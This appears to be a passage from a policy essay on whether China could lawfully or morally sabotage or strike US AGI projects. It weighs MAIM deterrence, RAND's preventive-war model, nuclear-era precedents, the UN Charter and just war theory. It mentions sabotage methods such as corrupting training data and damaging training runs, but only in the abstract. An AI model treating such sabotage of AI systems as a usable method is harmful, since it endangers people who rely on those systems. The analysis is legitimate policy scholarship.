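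If they are right, the side that reaches AGI first is the one more likely to attack, and if America is ahead, that side is the United States. CNAS has recommended that the US government rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, has also urged American agencies to work out what intelligence would justify military strikes on Chinese data centers. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea of striking data centers over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". Chinese officials can read these proposals, which give them a reason to doubt American promises of restraint.

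The RAND framework, as quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, has four variables: the expected shift in power, how well preventive measures would work, what a state would lose by taking them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The simple model omits the last variable. A government that expects a war anyway will think it has less to lose by starting one now, before its rival gets stronger. The risk is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a lasting military lead to whoever gets it first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a government that has fallen behind can expect to catch up.

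RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary that an Argentine military faculty reposted, notes that uncertainty about what AGI will do may strengthen the pressure to act but may also discourage leaders from taking great risks.

The RAND paper advises spreading AI work across hardened data centers with spare capacity, so that no attack could stop it. MAIM calls for the opposite, since it depends on each country's projects staying vulnerable. American leasing policy follows neither plan. The Army's offers are spread across many bases, while Portsmouth would concentrate 10 gigawatts in one Ohio county.

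In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an April 2025 article, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence stable. A country can expand its data centers and training runs so gradually that no single step seems worth a war, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Companies could also rebuild what an attacker destroyed or move their training elsewhere. A Chinese threat of sabotage might lack credibility because, as Wildeford and Delaney read it, the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think China could probably steal American models, which would keep it competitive at far less risk.

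Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by stopping the project through sabotage, not by retaliation, so the saboteur doesn't need a surviving arsenal or a culprit to punish. They also defend vague thresholds, noting that American generals have never said exactly how large a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has wanted to test that limit. They expect today's norms to change as governments come to understand the danger, pointing out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

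Hendrycks and Khoja are right about retaliation, but their answer on rebuilding is weaker. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make the related objection that a state that gives up its AI program to avoid sabotage loses the program anyway, so it may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend heavily on protection and might steer it toward less alarming methods. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would delay a program, but delay is much less than the stalemate that the original paper promised.

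Progress toward the threshold preferred in the MAIM proposal, AI research that runs without people, is also gradual. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that AI coding agents may already be an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. An American company could cross the threshold over several years without any single event that a foreign government would recognize.

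Delaney has put numbers on the theory:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through attacks | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. The first two alone give 42% for attacks that cause a serious delay. Delaney counts cyberattacks and thinks each harsher measure is much less likely than the one before, so the 42% is compatible with RAND's low probability of war if China would hack American developers and stop there. The percentages are one researcher's guesses, and they concern superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI.

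Rendall and his colleagues doubt that either country would start a preventive war under present conditions. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity. Superintelligence will be harder to dismiss as AI improves. Rendall and his colleagues think a government that could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They also expect an AI race to make a war over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips.

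Russia may be more dangerous than China in this respect. It has little prospect of building competitive AI, so it would lose more from an American breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models.

These predictions depend on how large *L* is, and Fearon, the theorist of the commitment problem, questions whether it is large. In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, he considers whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, for instance by finding submarines or shooting down every missile. He argues that countermeasures could thwart such efforts, according to Rendall and his colleagues. If China could still destroy American cities after an American breakthrough, Washington could not simply dictate terms, and the commitment problem would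 be much less severe. China could therefore protect itself by making its nuclear forces harder to destroy, rather than by acting against American data centers.

### The nuclear record

The Soviet Union responded to the American state program to build an atomic bomb in the 1940s by stealing from it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied it. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program a year or two. The Soviet Union faced little retaliation. Britain imprisoned Fuchs and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, but neither country attacked the Soviet Union.

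The United States had a nuclear monopoly for those four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet program, even though Burdette and Demelash think an attack is relatively more likely when a leading power has a monopoly to protect. Some people wanted the United States to act. Even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, spoke in favor of threatening the Soviet Union with war, though scholars dispute how far he meant to go.

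Stealing a model could be more useful than stealing a bomb design. Even with a stolen design, Soviet engineers needed years to produce plutonium, whereas copied model weights are ready to run. But the thief needs enough chips to run them, and a stolen model goes out of date while its developer trains the next one.

In the 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, preferring to let China test a bomb, which it did a month later.

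Those officials were nearly certain that the Chinese program was real, so *q* was high. They still held back, partly because State Department analysts expected a small Chinese arsenal to change the balance of power very little. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but fallout from the test showed that China had used enriched uranium, so a raid on the suspected plutonium plants might not have prevented the test.

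In 1969, Soviet diplomats asked American officials how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites. This was the second time China had been a possible target of preventive attack. Chinese leaders might conclude that great powers do consider such attacks, or that they usually decide against them.

In June 2025 American bombers and cruise missiles hit three Iranian nuclear sites, causing significant damage, according to The Washington Times (2026). Iran responded by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within days. International inspectors could no longer account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Eight months later the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again, in a much larger war with wider aims.

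Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, but that case is a poor guide to an attack on the United States. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the United States was willing to accept the consequences of striking it. China or Russia would be attacking the country with the world's most powerful armed forces.

After the raid, Chinese state media expressed concern that China's own underground nuclear sites were vulnerable, according to a US Air Force think tank report described in The Washington Times. Beijing's response was otherwise muted. That concern is a reason to build better defenses.

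### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. The main exception is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack, even if a state directs it.

Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack. The usual test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Attacking a data center due to open in 2028 would be hard to justify under this test, because there is plenty of time for deliberation.

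Some legal scholars want to relax the imminence rule for weapons that could strike before a state could respond, while others think AI doesn't change the law in any essential way. Even the looser rule would require a grave threat of force. A model that might one day help its government build better weapons is several steps away from posing such a threat.

The Security Council could authorize force against an AI project under Article 42, but the United States would veto any such resolution. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

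The UN Charter also bans threats of force, which creates a legal problem for MAIM. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be. If China publicly warned that it would bomb an American AGI project, the warning would probably be illegal even if China never attacked.

The law is much more permissive lower down the ladder:

| Measure | Likely position in international law |
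|---|---|
| Diplomatic protest or trade restrictions | Generally lawful, subject to trade agreements |
| Espionage | No general ban in peacetime, though spies commit crimes under local law |
| Corrupting training data | Probably not a use of force, but may violate sovereignty |
| Cyberattack that physically destroys equipment | May be a use of force |
| Missile strike | A use of force, unlawful without self-defense or Security Council approval |

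The judgment on training data comes from *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. According to the paper, the vast majority of cyber operations are likely to fall below the threshold for a use of force. It notes that many lawyers think Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, did cross it, although no state has officially said so. So a saboteur who corrupts a training run breaks fewer rules than one who burns out the cooling system, even if both delay the project by six months.

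A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is meant to extend self-defense further. Its Article XII treats superintelligence anywhere on earth as a threat to every party and provides that self-defense under Article 51 may require action before anyone builds it. Governments have not adopted the draft. If they did, it would bind only the countries that joined, and the UN Charter would override it wherever the two conflicted.

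American conduct has weakened the legal case Washington could make after an attack. In 2002, the Bush administration claimed a broad right to act against emerging threats. After the 2025 strikes, the United States told the Security Council it had acted in collective self-defense with Israel. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, a critique of the 2026 war, argues that the older doctrines were contested but at least tried to work within the law. A Chinese lawyer could cite these precedents, but Beijing would first have to abandon its own position, because it condemned the 2025 strikes as a violation of the Charter.

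### Would it be right?

The moral case for prevention rests on what might happen if nobody acted. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression, which makes sabotage a form of self-defense. People in other countries would have no vote over a government that had gained permanent power over them, and they could die in a disaster whose risks they had never accepted if the developer lost control of its superintelligence. If other states waited until the danger was imminent, they might be too late to stop it.

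This argument is fairly persuasive for measures that hurt nobody. If there were a 7% chance of a program that would end a country's independence, reading the email of the program's developers would be a mild response. Covert sabotage is harder to justify, because a corrupted model may end up running in hospitals or power grids, where its failures would harm people who had no part in the program.

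Killing people requires much stronger justification. The philosopher Michael Walzer, who defended Israel's first strike in 1967, set three conditions in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The enemy must show a clear intention to injure and be actively preparing to do so, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. Someone in Beijing might argue that AGI makes waiting dangerous. But the published leases and the Genesis awards don't come close to showing that Washington intends to attack China, and American slogans about winning a race don't show it either. Walzer rejected wars fought only to preserve the balance of power, because some state is always gaining on another.

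The victims of an attack on a commercial data center would include electricians and security guards who have threatened nobody. The attacker could not be sure that the program it feared was real. An attack could also start a nuclear war and kill far more people than it was meant to protect.

A principle that allowed such attacks would be hard to limit to American sites. China's government directs where its computing hubs go and funds AI research, so Washington could use the same argument to justify attacking those hubs. The fear of losing control of superintelligence applies to Chinese developers as much as to OpenAI. If China's government sabotaged American projects for that reason, it would have to restrain its own projects too, or admit that its concern was who would build superintelligence first.

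Just war theory also treats force as a last resort. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a response to MAIM, proposes that the great powers rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. China and the United States have only begun to discuss AI safety. Beijing is not known to have asked for an inspection of any federal site. Until it asks and Washington refuses, it could hardly claim to have no alternative to an attack.
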